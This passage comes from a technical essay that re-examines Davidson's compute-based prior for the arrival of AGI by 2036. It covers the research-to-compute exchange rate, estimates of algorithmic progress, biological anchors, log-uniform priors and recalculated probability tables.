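| $1, if prices fell by 11 orders of magnitude | 58.7 | 12.6% | 21.5% | 6.9% | 12.3% |
| $10 | 55.4 | 13.1% | 22.3% | 7.1% | 12.6% |
| $100 | 52.0 | 13.6% | 23.1% | 7.2% | 12.8% |
| The perceptron of 1960 (about $1,100) | 48.6 | 14.2% | 24.0% | 7.4% | 13.1% |

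The disagreement over prices has little effect on the forecast. Using 67 failures instead of 59 lowers it by 0.3 to 1.7 percentage points. Counting from a single operation adds 19 failures but lowers the forecast by less than two points when X is 5. Future spending matters far more. Raising it from $100 million to $100 billion increases every forecast in the table by more than two-thirds.

Davidson reports that starting at $10 would add about one percentage point to the forecast and starting at $100 would add about two. The table shows smaller effects. With X at 1 and $100 billion of spending, the increases are 0.8 and 1.6 points, but with X at 5 they are at most 0.3 and 0.5. More optimistic inputs give increases close to Davidson's. If the yearly first-trial probability is 1/100 and X is 1, M is only 6, and starting at $10 raises the forecast for $100 billion of spending from 24.6% to 25.5%,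 while starting at $100 raises it to 26.6%.

The effect shrinks as M grows because failures make up a smaller share of the sum M + n + m. Starting at $100 instead of $1 removes 6.6 failures. With $100 million of spending, the sum is 88 when X is 1, and removing 6.6 raises the forecast by about 8% of its value. When X is 5, the sum is 161 and the forecast rises by only about 4% of its value. That forecast was also much lower to begin with, so the increase in percentage points is less than a third as large. As with calendar years, a forecaster with a high median learns little from failures, so removing a few has little effect.

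These comparisons keep M fixed, but M is counted from the starting level, so raising that level a hundredfold also raises the amount of compute at which AGI was 50% likely a hundredfold. When X is 1, that amount is about 2 × 10¹¹ operations if counting starts at $1, but 2 × 10¹³ if it starts at $100. A forecaster who believed AGI was 50% likely at the lower amount should subtract 6.6 doublings from both M and n. The effect of the later start is then roughly twice as large. With $100 million of spending, the forecast rises from 12.6% to 14.9% when X is 1, and from 6.9% to 7.5% when X is 5.

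Hardly anyone would dispute Davidson's assumption that a dollar's worth of compute, 650,000 operations, could not have produced AGI in 1956. But the reasons for dismissing that amount apply almost as well to $100 worth, and to everything researchers trained in the 1960s, so the assumption rules out very little. Starting the count later excludes those attempts too, but it changes the forecast substantially only if the start is much later, for instance at an amount of compute comparable to what a human brain uses.

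## How is the chance of success per doubling chosen?

The remaining input is M, the prior median. Davidson based the calendar-year value on how long ambitious research fields had taken to reach their goals. There is no similar record for doublings of compute, because fields such as nuclear power didn't advance by training larger computer programs. Davidson instead converts the calendar-year judgement, a first-trial probability of 1/300, into doublings of compute in two steps.

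### From years to doublings of compute

The first step turns years into research effort. The fields that Davidson used to arrive at 1/300 were mostly growing, so a century of work in one of them means a century of expanding work. Davidson assumes that a typical field grows by 4.3% a year, the average growth in the effective number of researchers in the United States from 1930 to 2014. At that rate a field's total researcher-years double every 16.5 years, and the median of 299 years contains

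299 × log₂(1.043) = 18.2 doublings

Counting these doublings would give the same forecast as counting years if AI research had grown at the typical rate, but it grew faster. Davidson uses a rate of 11% a year, based on the growth in peer-reviewed AI papers over two decades. At that rate, the 64 years to 2020 contain 9.6 doublings of researcher-years, compared with 3.9 for a typical field. The 16 years to 2036 contain another 2.4. The researcher-year prior therefore gives a chance of AGI by 2036 of 2.4/(18.2 + 9.6 + 2.4), or 8%, compared with 4.2% for calendar years.

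The second step multiplies the 18.2 doublings by X, the number of doublings of compute worth one doubling of researcher-years. With Davidson's preferred X of 5, the product, M, is about 91. The first doubling has a 1/(M + 1) chance of success, or about 1 in 92, and the first 1% increase has a chance of about 1 in 6,300.

Both steps depend on debatable figures. The 4.3% average gives large fields more weight, and Davidson points out that it could come from a few big fields growing at 1% and many small ones growing at 8%. AI was a small field for most of its history, which is a reason to choose a higher rate. At 8.6%, the top of the range for individual fields, M nearly doubles to 178, and the chance of AGI by 2036, with $100 million spent on the largest system, falls from 6.9% to 4.5%.

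The 18.2 doublings describe research in a typical field, but X compares research with compute within AI. Multiplying them also relies on the unstated assumption that doubling research on AI advances AI about as much as doubling research in another field advances that field.

### Where the value of 5 came from

Davidson based X on an OpenAI result on image recognition. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) trained later designs, mostly from public code, and measured how much compute each needed to match AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. AlexNet is the 2012 network that set off the modern wave of interest in neural networks. By 2019 the most efficient design needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet had.

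A 44-fold saving is about 5.5 halvings. Over the same seven years, if researcher-years grew by 11% a year, they doubled about once. One doubling of research had therefore saved as much compute as 5.5 doublings would have supplied, which gives an X of 5.5. (Using 1.05 doublings of research instead of one gives 5.2.)

The inputs to this estimate are uncertain. Hernandez and Brown note that AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training images. If its developers had stopped there, the saving would have been 30-fold and X would be 4.7. The field's growth rate affects X more. Davidson's sources give rates from 3% to 21% a year, depending on whether they count papers, researchers or conference attendance. With the original 44-fold saving, X is 18 at 3% growth and 2.8 at 21%.

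Efficiency on an old test also leaves out a lot of what researchers do. It measures how little compute people need to repeat something that was already possible, and Hernandez and Brown argue that new capabilities probably account for more of the progress in AI. Davidson accepts that 5.5 may be too low because it doesn't count the discovery of designs that do new things.

Davidson argues that an X of 5 is consistent with the claim that compute drives AI progress. A doubling of compute then matters less than a doubling of researcher-years, but compute can still matter more in total because it has grown so much faster. The largest training runs grew 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018, according to figures that Hernandez and Brown cite, which is 18 doublings in six years. Researcher-years grew by about 0.9 doublings over the same period, worth 4.5 doublings of compute when X is 5. On these figures,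 compute contributed four times as much as research.

The estimate also stretches the rules of the thought experiment, because the recluse is not supposed to know things like a result about ImageNet. Davidson admits that the method is "not strictly allowed", but says the result serves only as a light anchor for the relative importance of research and compute, as if someone had told the recluse this one extra fact. Using some evidence about X is reasonable, since the recluse has no other way to choose it. But M is proportional to X, so a forecast that uses X depends heavily on this one fact.

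### Later measurements

Researchers have since measured the same kind of progress in language models, so the ImageNet result is now mainly of historical interest. These measurements convert to X in the same way. At 11% annual growth, researcher-years double 0.15 times a year, so X is the number of times the compute requirement halves in a year, divided by 0.15.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, fitted a statistical model to more than 200 language model evaluations from 2012 to 2023. They found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. That raises X to 10, with a range of 6 to 16. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a similar rate, a two- to sixfold improvement each year, citing a 2024 study.

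Later estimates are higher still. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) places models on a common scale of capability and relates their scores to training compute and release date. Its central estimate is that the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold each year. The estimate is ninefold, with a range of 3 to 40, when only models that set a new record for algorithmic quality are included. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper about how governments could restrain advanced AI, reports published estimates from threefold to sixtyfold.

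| Source of estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | X, if researcher-years grow 11% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown, images | 1.7-fold | 5.2 |
| Ho and colleagues, language models | 2.8-fold | 10 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, most capable models | 6-fold | 17 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, best algorithms | 9-fold (3 to 40) | 21 (11 to 35) |
| *The Closing Window*, published range | 3- to 60-fold | 11 to 39 |

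The values in the last column are probably too high, because AI research may well have grown faster than 11% a year during the boom these studies cover. If researcher-years grew by 21% a year, every value of X in the table would fall by almost half, and the figure from Ho and colleagues would return to about 5. But their method measures only the initial training of a language model. Including later improvements, such as fine-tuning and prompting a model to reason step by step, would raise X.

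A more basic problem is that better algorithms may not be the work of researchers alone. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the inventions behind the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues estimated for 2012 to 2023. They removed or replaced the improvements in a small modern language model one at a time and measured how much more compute it needed. Together, the improvements they tested reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of ten. Including others from published work kept the total reduction below a factor of 100.

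Much of the missing gain seems to come from inventions that save more compute the more of it a developer uses. The main one is the Transformer, the design behind modern language models, which replaced the LSTM. When Gundlach and colleagues trained both designs at several sizes, the Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times less to reach a higher one. When they extended these trends to 2023 training budgets, they could account for a 3,360-fold total gain. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain came from two changes whose benefits depend on scale, the switch to Transformers and a better balance between model size and training data.

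This evidence lowers X. The 3,360-fold gain corresponds to an X of 7, while the gain of less than 100-fold at small scale corresponds to an X below 4. Counting only improvements that work equally well at every scale leaves a 2.6-fold gain in eleven years and an X of about 0.8. That is too low to use as an estimate, because it leaves out the Transformer, which still had to be invented. But X depends heavily on whether we credit a gain to the invention or to compute when the invention helps only because compute has grown. Gundlach and colleagues write that compute rather than time may explain most algorithmic progress.

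Their large-scale figures warrant some caution, however, because the biggest Transformer in their scaling experiments had about 29 million parameters, and the estimate for 2023 extrapolates the trend across several orders of magnitude of compute. They also acknowledge that more careful tuning might have improved the LSTMs' results, which would shrink the gap.

They also found a problem with the measurement. Suppose developers train ever larger Transformers of one fixed design, a mixture of experts, which uses only part of its network at a time. The models' algorithmic efficiency appears to grow by 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, which would make X 4.7. Compared with ordinary Transformers, they have a constant twofold advantage, which would make X zero. Since the models are the same in both cases, a figure for algorithmic progress means little without a stated baseline.

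### When an exchange rate exists at all

These results also undermine the assumption that X is a single number. Suppose the level of AI technology, A, depends on total researcher-years, R, and compute, C, in this way:

A = R^α × C^β

Doubling R multiplies A by 2^α, and X doublings of C multiply it by 2^(βX). The two are equal when X = α/β, however much research and compute there already is. Economists call α and β elasticities. Each is the percentage by which technology improves when the corresponding input grows by 1%. (Davidson writes the ratio the other way up, as β/α, in a footnote, but that contradicts the definition of X, which has to rise when research becomes more important.)

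Davidson notes that this definition works only if the elasticity of substitution between research and compute is 1. This elasticity measures how easily one can replace the other, and the formula above is the standard case in which it equals 1. If it has any other value, X changes with the amounts of research and compute, and the definition is, in Davidson's word, "ill-posed".

Suppose, for example, that the inputs were perfect substitutes, so that technology depended on their sum, R + C. With 9 units of research and 1 of compute, doubling the research adds 9 units. To match that, compute would have to grow from 1 unit to 10, which is 3.3 doublings. With 1 unit of research and 9 of compute, doubling the research adds only 1 unit, and compute can match it by growing from 9 to 10, which is 0.15 doublings. X is more than twenty times smaller in the second case, though the relationship between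 the inputs and technology is the same. If the inputs were useless without each other, like left and right shoes, X could be anything from zero to infinity, depending on which was in short supply.

The Transformer results suggest that the relationship doesn't fit the standard case. Switching from LSTMs saved the equivalent of 3 doublings of compute in the easier comparison and nearly 5 in the harder one, so the same research saved more where compute was plentiful. X would then have been low when researchers had little compute, and would have risen since. Ho and colleagues tested models in which algorithms change how performance scales with compute. These fitted the data about as well as their preferred model, which has no such effect, so the data don't show whether the effect exists.

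The compute prior applies one value of X to every doubling, from the 650,000 operations that a dollar bought in 1956 to GPT-3 and beyond. But an X measured on the neural networks of the 2010s and 2020s is weak evidence of what research was worth in 1960, when nobody could have trained a useful Transformer even with full instructions.

### What the forecast looks like for different exchange rates

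Davidson calculates the chance of AGI by 2036 with X at 1, 5 and 10. The table shows the results for two levels of spending on the largest system in 2036. (On the published web page both sets of results carry the label "$100 million", but the second set is for $100 billion.)

| First-trial probability per year | Calendar-year prior | $100 million, X = 1 | $100 million, X = 5 | $100 million, X = 10 | $100 billion, X = 1 | $100 billion, X = 5 | $100 billion, X = 10 |
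|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | 8.9% | 15% | 11% | 8.7% | 25% | 20% | 15% |
| 1/300 | 4.2% | 13% | 7.0% | 4.4% | 22% | 13% | 8.1% |
| 1/1000 | 1.5% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.6% | 15% | 5.5% | 3.1% |

The formula m/(M + n + m) reproduces these figures closely. For a first-trial probability of 1/300 and an X of 10, M is 182. With 59 doublings behind us in 2020 and 11 to come by 2036 if spending reaches $100 million, the chance is

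11.1/(181.6 + 58.7 + 11.1) = 4.4%

Davidson weights the two levels of spending equally and prefers an X of 5 with a first-trial probability of 1/300, which gives a forecast of 9.5%. From the results, Davidson draws a range of 2% to 25%.

Cutting X from 10 to 1 makes M ten times smaller but only triples the forecast for $100 million, from 4.4% to 13%. A smaller M is a more optimistic starting assumption, but it also makes the 59 doublings that have already failed stronger evidence that AGI is hard, which offsets much of the optimism. Even if M were zero, the forecast couldn't exceed 16% with $100 million of spending or 26% with $100 billion, and the top row is already close to those limits when X is 1. The choice of X affects sceptics' forecasts more, because in the bottom row the same change multiplies the forecast by about five.

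In the table, a higher X surprisingly makes AGI less likely by 2036. The newer studies mostly raise X, so finding that algorithms improve faster than Davidson thought would lower the forecast. For example, raising X from 5 to 20 would lower it from 6.9% to 2.6% for $100 million, and from 12% to 4.8% for $100 billion.

This happens because X affects only M. If research is very productive, matching it with compute alone takes many doublings, so M is large. But the compute prior leaves out the research that people have done on AI, or will do by 2036. As a result, the median amounts of compute become absurd. An X of 5 implies a 50% chance of AGI by about 10³³ operations, some five billion times what GPT-3 used. An X of 10 implies 10⁶⁰, and an X of 20 implies 10¹¹⁵.

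The natural repair is to count both inputs, as in the combined measure of labour and compute that Davidson suggests as an improvement. When X is 5, the 9.6 doublings of researcher-years before 2020 are worth 48 doublings of compute, and the 2.4 expected by 2036 are worth 12. Adding these to the doublings of compute gives

(11.1 + 12.0)/(90.8 + 58.7 + 48.2 + 11.1 + 12.0) = 10.5%

for $100 million of spending. The same calculation gives 13.5% when X is 1, 9.5% when it is 10 and 8.8% when it is 20. As X grows, the forecast approaches the 8% of the researcher-year prior instead of falling towards zero. So much of the apparent importance of X comes from leaving research out of the count. A forecaster who believes the higher estimates of algorithmic progress shouldn't simply put them into the compute prior and conclude that AGI is unlikely.

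### The effect of fewer virtual successes

All these figures assume one virtual success. Under the compute prior, using half a virtual success instead, the bottom of Davidson's range, can make a large difference. When trials are very small, the chance of AGI within the next m doublings, after n failures and with v virtual successes, is

1 − ((s + n)/(s + n + m))^v, where s = v/(first-trial probability)

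With one virtual success this reduces to m/(s + n + m), which is the earlier formula with s in place of M. (The two are practically equal when each trial is small.) With half a virtual success and a first-trial probability of 1/300 a year, s is 150 years. The conversion turns that into 9.1 doublings of researcher-years, or 9.1 doublings of compute if X is 1. For $100 billion of spending, the forecast is

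1 − ((9.1 + 58.7)/(9.1 + 58.7 + 21.1))^0.5 = 13%

compared with 22% for one virtual success. The next table applies the formula to the other cases, still with a first-trial probability of 1/300. It uses 59 failures throughout, so two of the figures for one virtual success are slightly lower than the ones Davidson published.

| Spending in 2036 | X | One virtual success | Half a virtual success |
|---|---|---|---|
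| $100 million | 1 | 13% | 7.3% |
| $100 million | 5 | 6.9% | 4.9% |
| $100 million | 10 | 4.4% | 3.5% |
| $100 billion | 1 | 22% | 13% |
| $100 billion | 5 | 12% | 8.8% |
| $100 billion | 10 | 8.1% | 6.4% |

The same change had little effect on the calendar-year forecast. But when X is 1, the 59 failed doublings are three times the median, so the forecast depends heavily on how much a forecaster learns from each one. With sceptical inputs (a first-trial probability of 1/1000, an X of 10 and $100 million of spending), Davidson's forecast falls only from 1.6% to 1.5%.

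Davidson suggests that comparisons like these overstate the effect. Half a virtual success also lowers the chance of AGI in the first century of research from 25% to 23%, so keeping it at 25% requires a higher first-trial probability. But this correction makes little difference when failures dominate. Raising the first-trial probability to 1/257 restores the 25% but raises the forecast for $100 billion and an X of 1 by only about 0.2 percentage points.

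Uncertainty about X is a reason to use fewer virtual successes. Davidson credits the reviewers Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser with observing that the number should be low when the available comparisons disagree about how hard AGI is, because a forecaster who is unsure of the difficulty should learn more from failure. Estimates of X that differ by a factor of ten disagree in this way. A forecaster could instead keep several values of X and shift weight away from those that made AGI by 2020 most likely. Davidson tried something similar with two first-trial probabilities and found that mixing them also makes the forecaster learn more from failure, so using both methods risks counting the same uncertainty twice.

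## What changes if the computation done by brains and by evolution sets the scale?

Davidson's second way of choosing M skips the conversion from years to doublings. He picks an amount of compute by which AGI seems 50% likely and sets M to the number of doublings between the starting level and that amount. The amounts he tries come from biology, because the human brain is the only known system that can do everything AGI is supposed to do.

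Davidson considers three hypotheses. The lifetime hypothesis compares building AGI to a child growing up. It gives AGI a 50% chance by the time the largest AI system has used as much compute as a human brain uses in its first 30 years, about 10²⁴ FLOP. The evolution hypothesis compares building AGI to natural selection. It gives AGI a 50% chance by the time a system has used as much compute as the nervous systems of all animals used throughout evolution, about 10⁴¹ FLOP. The brain-debugging hypothesis gives AGI no chance below about 10²¹ FLOP. It assumes that AGI will need at least as much computing power as a brain, and that developers will have to run it for at least two weeks to find and fix its faults.

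Davidson doesn't literally believe any of these hypotheses and admits that they depart from the spirit of the exercise. Davidson's list of evidence that the recluse must ignore includes estimates of how much compute AGI needs and comparisons between AI systems and the brain. Davidson includes the hypotheses anyway because they give similar forecasts to the first method, which seems to make the findings more robust.

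### Where the biological figures come from

The two smaller figures depend on a single estimate of the brain's computing power. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and compared four ways of estimating it. The method Carlsmith trusts most estimates how many operations it would take to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to reproduce what it can do, and gives a plausible range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. Other methods scale up from AI systems that imitate one part of the brain, or derive an upper limit from the brain's energy use. Carlsmith concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is more likely than not enough to match the brain, and that the chance of needing more than 10²¹ is less than 10%. At 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, thirty years (about 10⁹ seconds) gives Davidson's 10²⁴ FLOP, and two weeks (about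 10⁶ seconds) gives 10²¹.

Carlsmith estimates the computing power needed to run a system once someone has the right software, which may be very hard to create. Training a system usually takes far more compute than running it. In Carlsmith's example, an image-recognition network used about 10¹⁰ operations to classify a picture but about 10¹⁹ to train. The lifetime hypothesis allows for this by treating childhood as the training.

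The brain-debugging hypothesis depends on the least compute an AGI could run on, but Carlsmith estimates how much would be enough. He also points out that the most efficient way to do a task may not resemble the brain's. So his estimate gives no reason to rule out an AGI that runs on much less compute than a brain.

The evolution figure comes from the draft report by Ajeya Cotra that also supplied Davidson's price data. It assumes that about 10²¹ animals were alive at any one time, most of them with nervous systems no bigger than a nematode worm's, and that together they performed about 10²⁵ operations per second, slightly more than all the human brains alive today. Over about 10¹⁶ seconds, that comes to 10⁴¹ operations. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), the part of the draft that sets out these hypotheses, gives evolution substantially less weight than estimates based on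 how neural networks learn. Those estimates have medians between 10³¹ and 10³⁸ FLOP, depending on how long a system has to act before it gets useful feedback.

Later work has lowered the evolution figure slightly. In the draft summary *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, Ahuja and Schmidt convert the total energy that the Earth has received from the Sun into operations, using the efficiency of the human body or the human brain. This gives upper limits of 2 × 10⁴⁰ and 6 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP. Even the lower limit would reduce M by only about two doublings.

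A criticism by Nuño Sempere could matter more. Repeating evolution on a computer would mean simulating the animals' environment as well as their nervous systems, and the 10⁴¹ figure leaves out the compute needed for the environment. Ahuja and Schmidt set out to estimate it but found it hard to make progress. Without that estimate, 10⁴¹ isn't a safe upper limit on the compute needed to repeat evolution, although developers may find a route to AGI that needs much less.

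According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective on Astral Codex Ten, Cotra's forecast predicted the AI boom well, but its central date in the 2050s now seems implausibly late. This doesn't show that the biological figures were too high, because such a forecast also depends on how fast spending grows and algorithms improve.

### The lifetime and evolution versions

The lifetime version keeps the 1956 start. Going from the 650,000 operations that a dollar bought then to 10²⁴ takes 60.4 doublings, so M is about 60. GPT-3 had used nearly a third of a lifetime's compute by 2020, so by then this version would have given AGI about a 49% chance of having arrived. If spending on the largest system reaches $100 million by 2036, the forecast is

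11.1/(60.4 + 58.7 + 11.1) = 8.5%

With $100 billion it is 15%. Davidson's published figures are 8.9% and 16%, which again match a count of 56 failures instead of 59.

The evolution version starts counting at 10²¹ FLOP, because the brain-debugging hypothesis says that nothing smaller could have worked. From there to 10⁴¹ is 20 orders of magnitude, so M is 66.4 doublings. GPT-3 used 300 times the minimum, so only 8.2 doublings had failed by 2020. The forecast for $100 million is

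11.1/(66.4 + 8.2 + 11.1) = 13%

and for $100 billion it is 22%.

The evolution version gives the higher forecast, even though its median is 10¹⁷ times larger, because it includes fewer failures. The two versions have similar values of M, so the first doubling is about equally likely to succeed in both. If the evolution version had the same M but 59 failures instead of 8, its forecasts would be 8.1% and 14%, slightly below those of the lifetime version.

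Davidson doesn't combine the lifetime median with the late start, for three reasons. First, the lifetime hypothesis is optimistic, while the other two are cautious. Second, the lifetime hypothesis fits best with the idea that AGI might run on much less compute than a brain, which the brain-debugging hypothesis rules out. Third, the combination would put half the probability between 10²¹ and 10²⁴, a gap of only three orders of magnitude, which Davidson considers far too confident for such speculative hypotheses. Davidson reports that the combination leads to forecasts of 30% to 50%.

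The next table shows the formula's results for both starting levels, using the two medians from Davidson and the two ends of Cotra's range for neural networks. The calculation counts 59 failures from 1956.

| Compute by which AGI is 50% likely | 1956 start, $100 million | 1956 start, $100 billion | Start at 10²¹ FLOP, $100 million | Start at 10²¹ FLOP, $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP (lifetime) | 8.5% | 15% | 38% | 54% |
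| 10³¹ FLOP | 7.2% | 13% | 21% | 34% |
| 10³⁸ FLOP | 6.3% | 11% | 15% | 25% |
| 10⁴¹ FLOP (evolution) | 5.9% | 11% | 13% | 22% |

Moving the start to 10²¹ at least doubles every forecast. But with the 1956 start, the median hardly matters. Raising it by a factor of 10¹⁷ lowers the forecast for $100 million by less than three percentage points. This weakens Davidson's argument that the biological hypotheses make the findings more robust. Once a forecaster counts 59 failures, any median in this range gives much the same answer, so the lifetime version's agreement with the first method adds little support.

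A late start also makes the forecast depend more on Carlsmith's estimate of the brain's computing power. If that power is anywhere from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, the minimum for AGI is between 10¹⁹ and 10²³ FLOP. With $100 million of spending, the evolution version then gives an 11% to 15% chance of AGI by 2036, while the lifetime version gives 8% to 9%. If matching a brain took 10²¹ FLOP per second, the minimum would be 10²⁷ FLOP, slightly more than $100 million would buy in 2036, so the evolution version would give no chance of AGI by then.

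### Why an upper limit causes trouble

Some readers may think 50% is too low for the evolution hypothesis, since developers who had used as much compute as all of evolution would surely have built AGI. Davidson replies that the hypothesis is deliberately conservative, but he also says that the framework handles upper limits badly.

Davidson describes a forecaster who is certain that AGI needs more than 10²⁰ FLOP and 90% confident that it needs no more than 10⁴⁰. The forecaster may have no idea where in that range the requirement falls, but the prior can't represent this uncertainty. It makes AGI more than 50% likely by 10²³ FLOP and more than 75% likely by 10²⁹.

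A forecaster who is more confident that AGI will arrive by the end of the range must also expect it near the beginning, because the odds of success grow in proportion to the number of trials. Before any failures, the chance of success within m trials is m/(M + m), so the odds are m to M. If AGI is 90% likely within 20 orders of magnitude, the final odds are 9 to 1, so they must already be even after a ninth of that distance, or 2.2 orders of magnitude. At 95%, the final odds are 19 to 1, and AGI is 50% likely after only about one order of magnitude.

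The same thing happens with the evolution version. If AGI were 90% likely by 10⁴¹ FLOP, M would fall from 66 doublings to 7. The chance of AGI by 2036 would rise to 42% with $100 million of spending and 57% with $100 billion, even though the only new assumption is about an amount of compute that nobody will come near by then.

### Spreading the probability evenly

For forecasters who believe in an upper limit, Davidson recommends a log-uniform distribution, which gives every order of magnitude in a range the same probability. Davidson spreads 80% of the probability over the 20 orders of magnitude from 10²¹ to 10⁴¹ FLOP, so each one gets 4%, and sets aside the other 20% for the possibility that AGI needs more compute than evolution used.

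GPT-3 had used up about 2.5 of these orders of magnitude by 2020. (Davidson's footnote says 2.7, but this barely affects the result.) The failures so far therefore rule out about 10% of the probability, and dividing 4% by the remaining 90% gives each later order of magnitude about 4.4%. Spending $100 million in 2036 would cover another 3.3 orders of magnitude, and $100 billion would cover 6.3:

3.34 × 4.44% = 15%

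6.34 × 4.44% = 28%

(Davidson's summary table has 29% for the second, but the calculation in the footnote gives 28%.)

In the evolution version, the chance that the next tenfold increase in compute produces AGI starts at 4.8% and falls to 2.5% after 19 such increases have failed to produce it. Under the log-uniform distribution, the same 19 failures raise the chance from 4% to 17%, because each one narrows the range of compute in which AGI could still arrive. That makes sense for someone who is confident about the upper limit of that range, but it means that decades of failure make the forecaster more optimistic about the next attempt.

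The log-uniform forecasts are higher than the evolution version's only because they use an 80% chance of AGI by 10⁴¹ FLOP instead of 50%. With 50%, the log-uniform distribution would give 8.9% and 17%, below the evolution version's 13% and 22%. If the evolution version also used 80%, it would give 31% and 46%. So for the same probability of AGI by 10⁴¹ FLOP, the log-uniform distribution gives lower forecasts.

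### How the average reaches 15%

Davidson's central estimate for the compute prior gives equal weight to four forecasts, one from the first method and three from the biological figures.

| Forecast | Where counting starts | $100 million | $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| First method, X = 5 | $1 in 1956 | 7.0% | 13% |
| Lifetime version | $1 in 1956 | 8.9% | 16% |
| Evolution version | 10²¹ FLOP | 13% | 22% |
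| Log-uniform distribution | 10²¹ FLOP | 15% | 28% |
| Average | | 11% | 20% |

Giving the two levels of spending equal weight as well produces the report's headline figure of about 15%.

Two of the four forecasts in this average have a late start, meaning they ignore everything before 10²¹ FLOP. They average nearly 20%, while the two that start in 1956 average about 11%. Someone who rejects the late start should therefore use 11%. Davidson acknowledges that the late start is the main reason the estimate rises from roughly 10% under the first method to 15%. It also makes the forecast less sensitive to other changes. Using half a virtual success lowers the 15% only to 14%, but with no weight on late starts, the same change lowers Davidson's central figure from 12% to 9.2%.

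Davidson gives late starts this much weight because the brain-debugging hypothesis seems plausible if compute is an important driver of AI progress. But compute could be very important even if AGI needed much less of it than a brain uses. A late start is still reasonable, but its level is hard to choose. Starting at 10²¹ FLOP discards about 50 of the 59 failures, and the evolution version and the log-uniform distribution both rely on that start, so they aren't independent evidence. Davidson's overall estimate of 8% leaves out the log-uniform distribution but still gives half of the compute prior's weight to the evolution version.

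## Why does counting compute move probability into the 2020s and 2030s?

All the forecasts so far treat the years from 2021 to 2036 as one block. To see in which decades AGI is most likely to arrive, a forecaster needs the yearly chance, which is the probability that AGI arrives in a given year if it has not arrived earlier.

### The yearly chance of AGI

Let D be the number of doublings since the starting level, and g the number that take place in the coming year. Putting these in place of n and m in the formula m/(M + n + m) gives a chance of g/(M + D + g) for that year. With M at 91, M + D was about 150 at the end of 2020. One year's growth is tiny by comparison, so dropping it from the denominator makes almost no difference:

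yearly chance ≈ g/(M + D)

One doubling a year gives a chance of about 0.7%, and two give about 1.3%.

The denominator changes slowly because it contains every doubling since 1956, but g can change a lot from year to year. Between 1960 and 1987, when no system in Epoch AI's data broke the compute record, the yearly chance was zero. From 2012 to 2018, when the record doubled about three times a year, it was around 2%. The calendar-year prior counts exactly one trial every year, so its yearly chance, which was 0.27% in 2021, only drifts slowly downwards.

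The yearly chance of AGI depends on how fast compute grows, and the amount in use matters only through D. Under steady exponential growth, the yearly chance falls slowly because g, the number of doublings a year, stays constant while the failures accumulate. At 0.9 doublings a year, M + D grows by only 0.6% a year, so a rise in g from 0.900 to 0.906 would cancel the decline.

### Conversion and acceleration

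Davidson says the compute prior gives higher forecasts because the price of compute is falling fast and spending on it is rising fast, so many trials will take place by 2036. But compute can grow fast compared with research effort in a typical field or compared with its own past, and these affect the forecast differently.

Davidson converts years into doublings using the growth of research effort in a typical field. When X is 5, a median of 299 years becomes a median of 91 doublings, so one calendar-year trial is worth about 0.30 doublings. Between 1956 and 2020, the largest system's compute doubled 0.92 times a year on average, so an average year counts as about three calendar-year trials. That growth in compute is equivalent to research effort growing by nearly 14% a year, compared with Davidson's 4.3% for a typical field.

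Tripling the number of trials per year doesn't triple the forecast, because it also triples the failures. The 64 years to 2020 become 193 failed trials, and if compute keeps growing at its historical rate, the 16 years to 2036 supply 48 more:

48/(299 + 193 + 48) = 8.9%

This is a little over twice the calendar-year forecast of 4.2%, even though compute has not sped up. It is also exactly what the calendar-year prior gives for a first-trial probability of 1/100, because 299 trials take only 99 years at three trials a year. This version of the compute prior therefore implies a 50% chance of AGI within the first century of AI research, compared with 25% in Davidson's calendar-year judgement.

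The conversion makes the forecast much more optimistic, and whether a forecaster should accept it depends on how much growth in research inputs the original 25% already assumed. Davidson warns that anyone who chose the first-trial probability expecting these inputs to grow quickly, or based it on fields where they did, should give more weight to the calendar-year prior. Converting such a probability into doublings would count the same fast growth twice. Davidson tried to avoid this, but whether he succeeded is hard to check, because the technologies behind the 25% were successes and research effort on them may have grown unusually fast.

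The other possible cause is acceleration, meaning more doublings per year after 2020 than before. The next table compares Davidson's spending assumptions with a continuation of the historical rate to separate the two causes.

| Growth of compute from 2021 to 2036 | Doublings | Doublings per year | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not counted (calendar-year prior) | | | 4.2% |
| $100 million spent on the largest system in 2036 | 11.1 | 0.69 | 6.9% |
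| Same rate as from 1956 to 2020 | 14.7 | 0.92 | 8.9% |
| $100 billion spent on the largest system in 2036 | 21.1 | 1.32 | 12.3% |

In the $100 million case, compute grows more slowly than it did before 2020, so the whole rise from 4.2% to about 7% comes from conversion. The slower growth offsets two of the percentage points that conversion added. Only the $100 billion case includes acceleration, and even there conversion adds more (4.7 points) than acceleration does (3.4 points).

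Compute growth has varied a lot around its historical average, however. Even in the $100 billion case, compute grows less than half as fast as it did from 2012 to 2018. As that slowdown might suggest, the compute prior gives a falling yearly chance of AGI in the 2020s on Davidson's assumptions. Its forecast for 2036 is still higher than the calendar-year forecast because the failures are spread over all the years since 1956, including the decades when compute hardly grew.

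### The forecast to 2036 and to 2100

Davidson's graph of forecasts up to 2100 uses a path between the two spending cases. Davidson assumes that spending on the largest system rises to $1 billion by 2036 and then stays constant, and that compute becomes a hundred times cheaper by 2036, after which its price halves every two and a half years. Davidson calls the assumptions beyond 2036 crude. The figures that follow come from applying the formula to this path, with M at 91 and 59 doublings by 2020, and are not Davidson's own.

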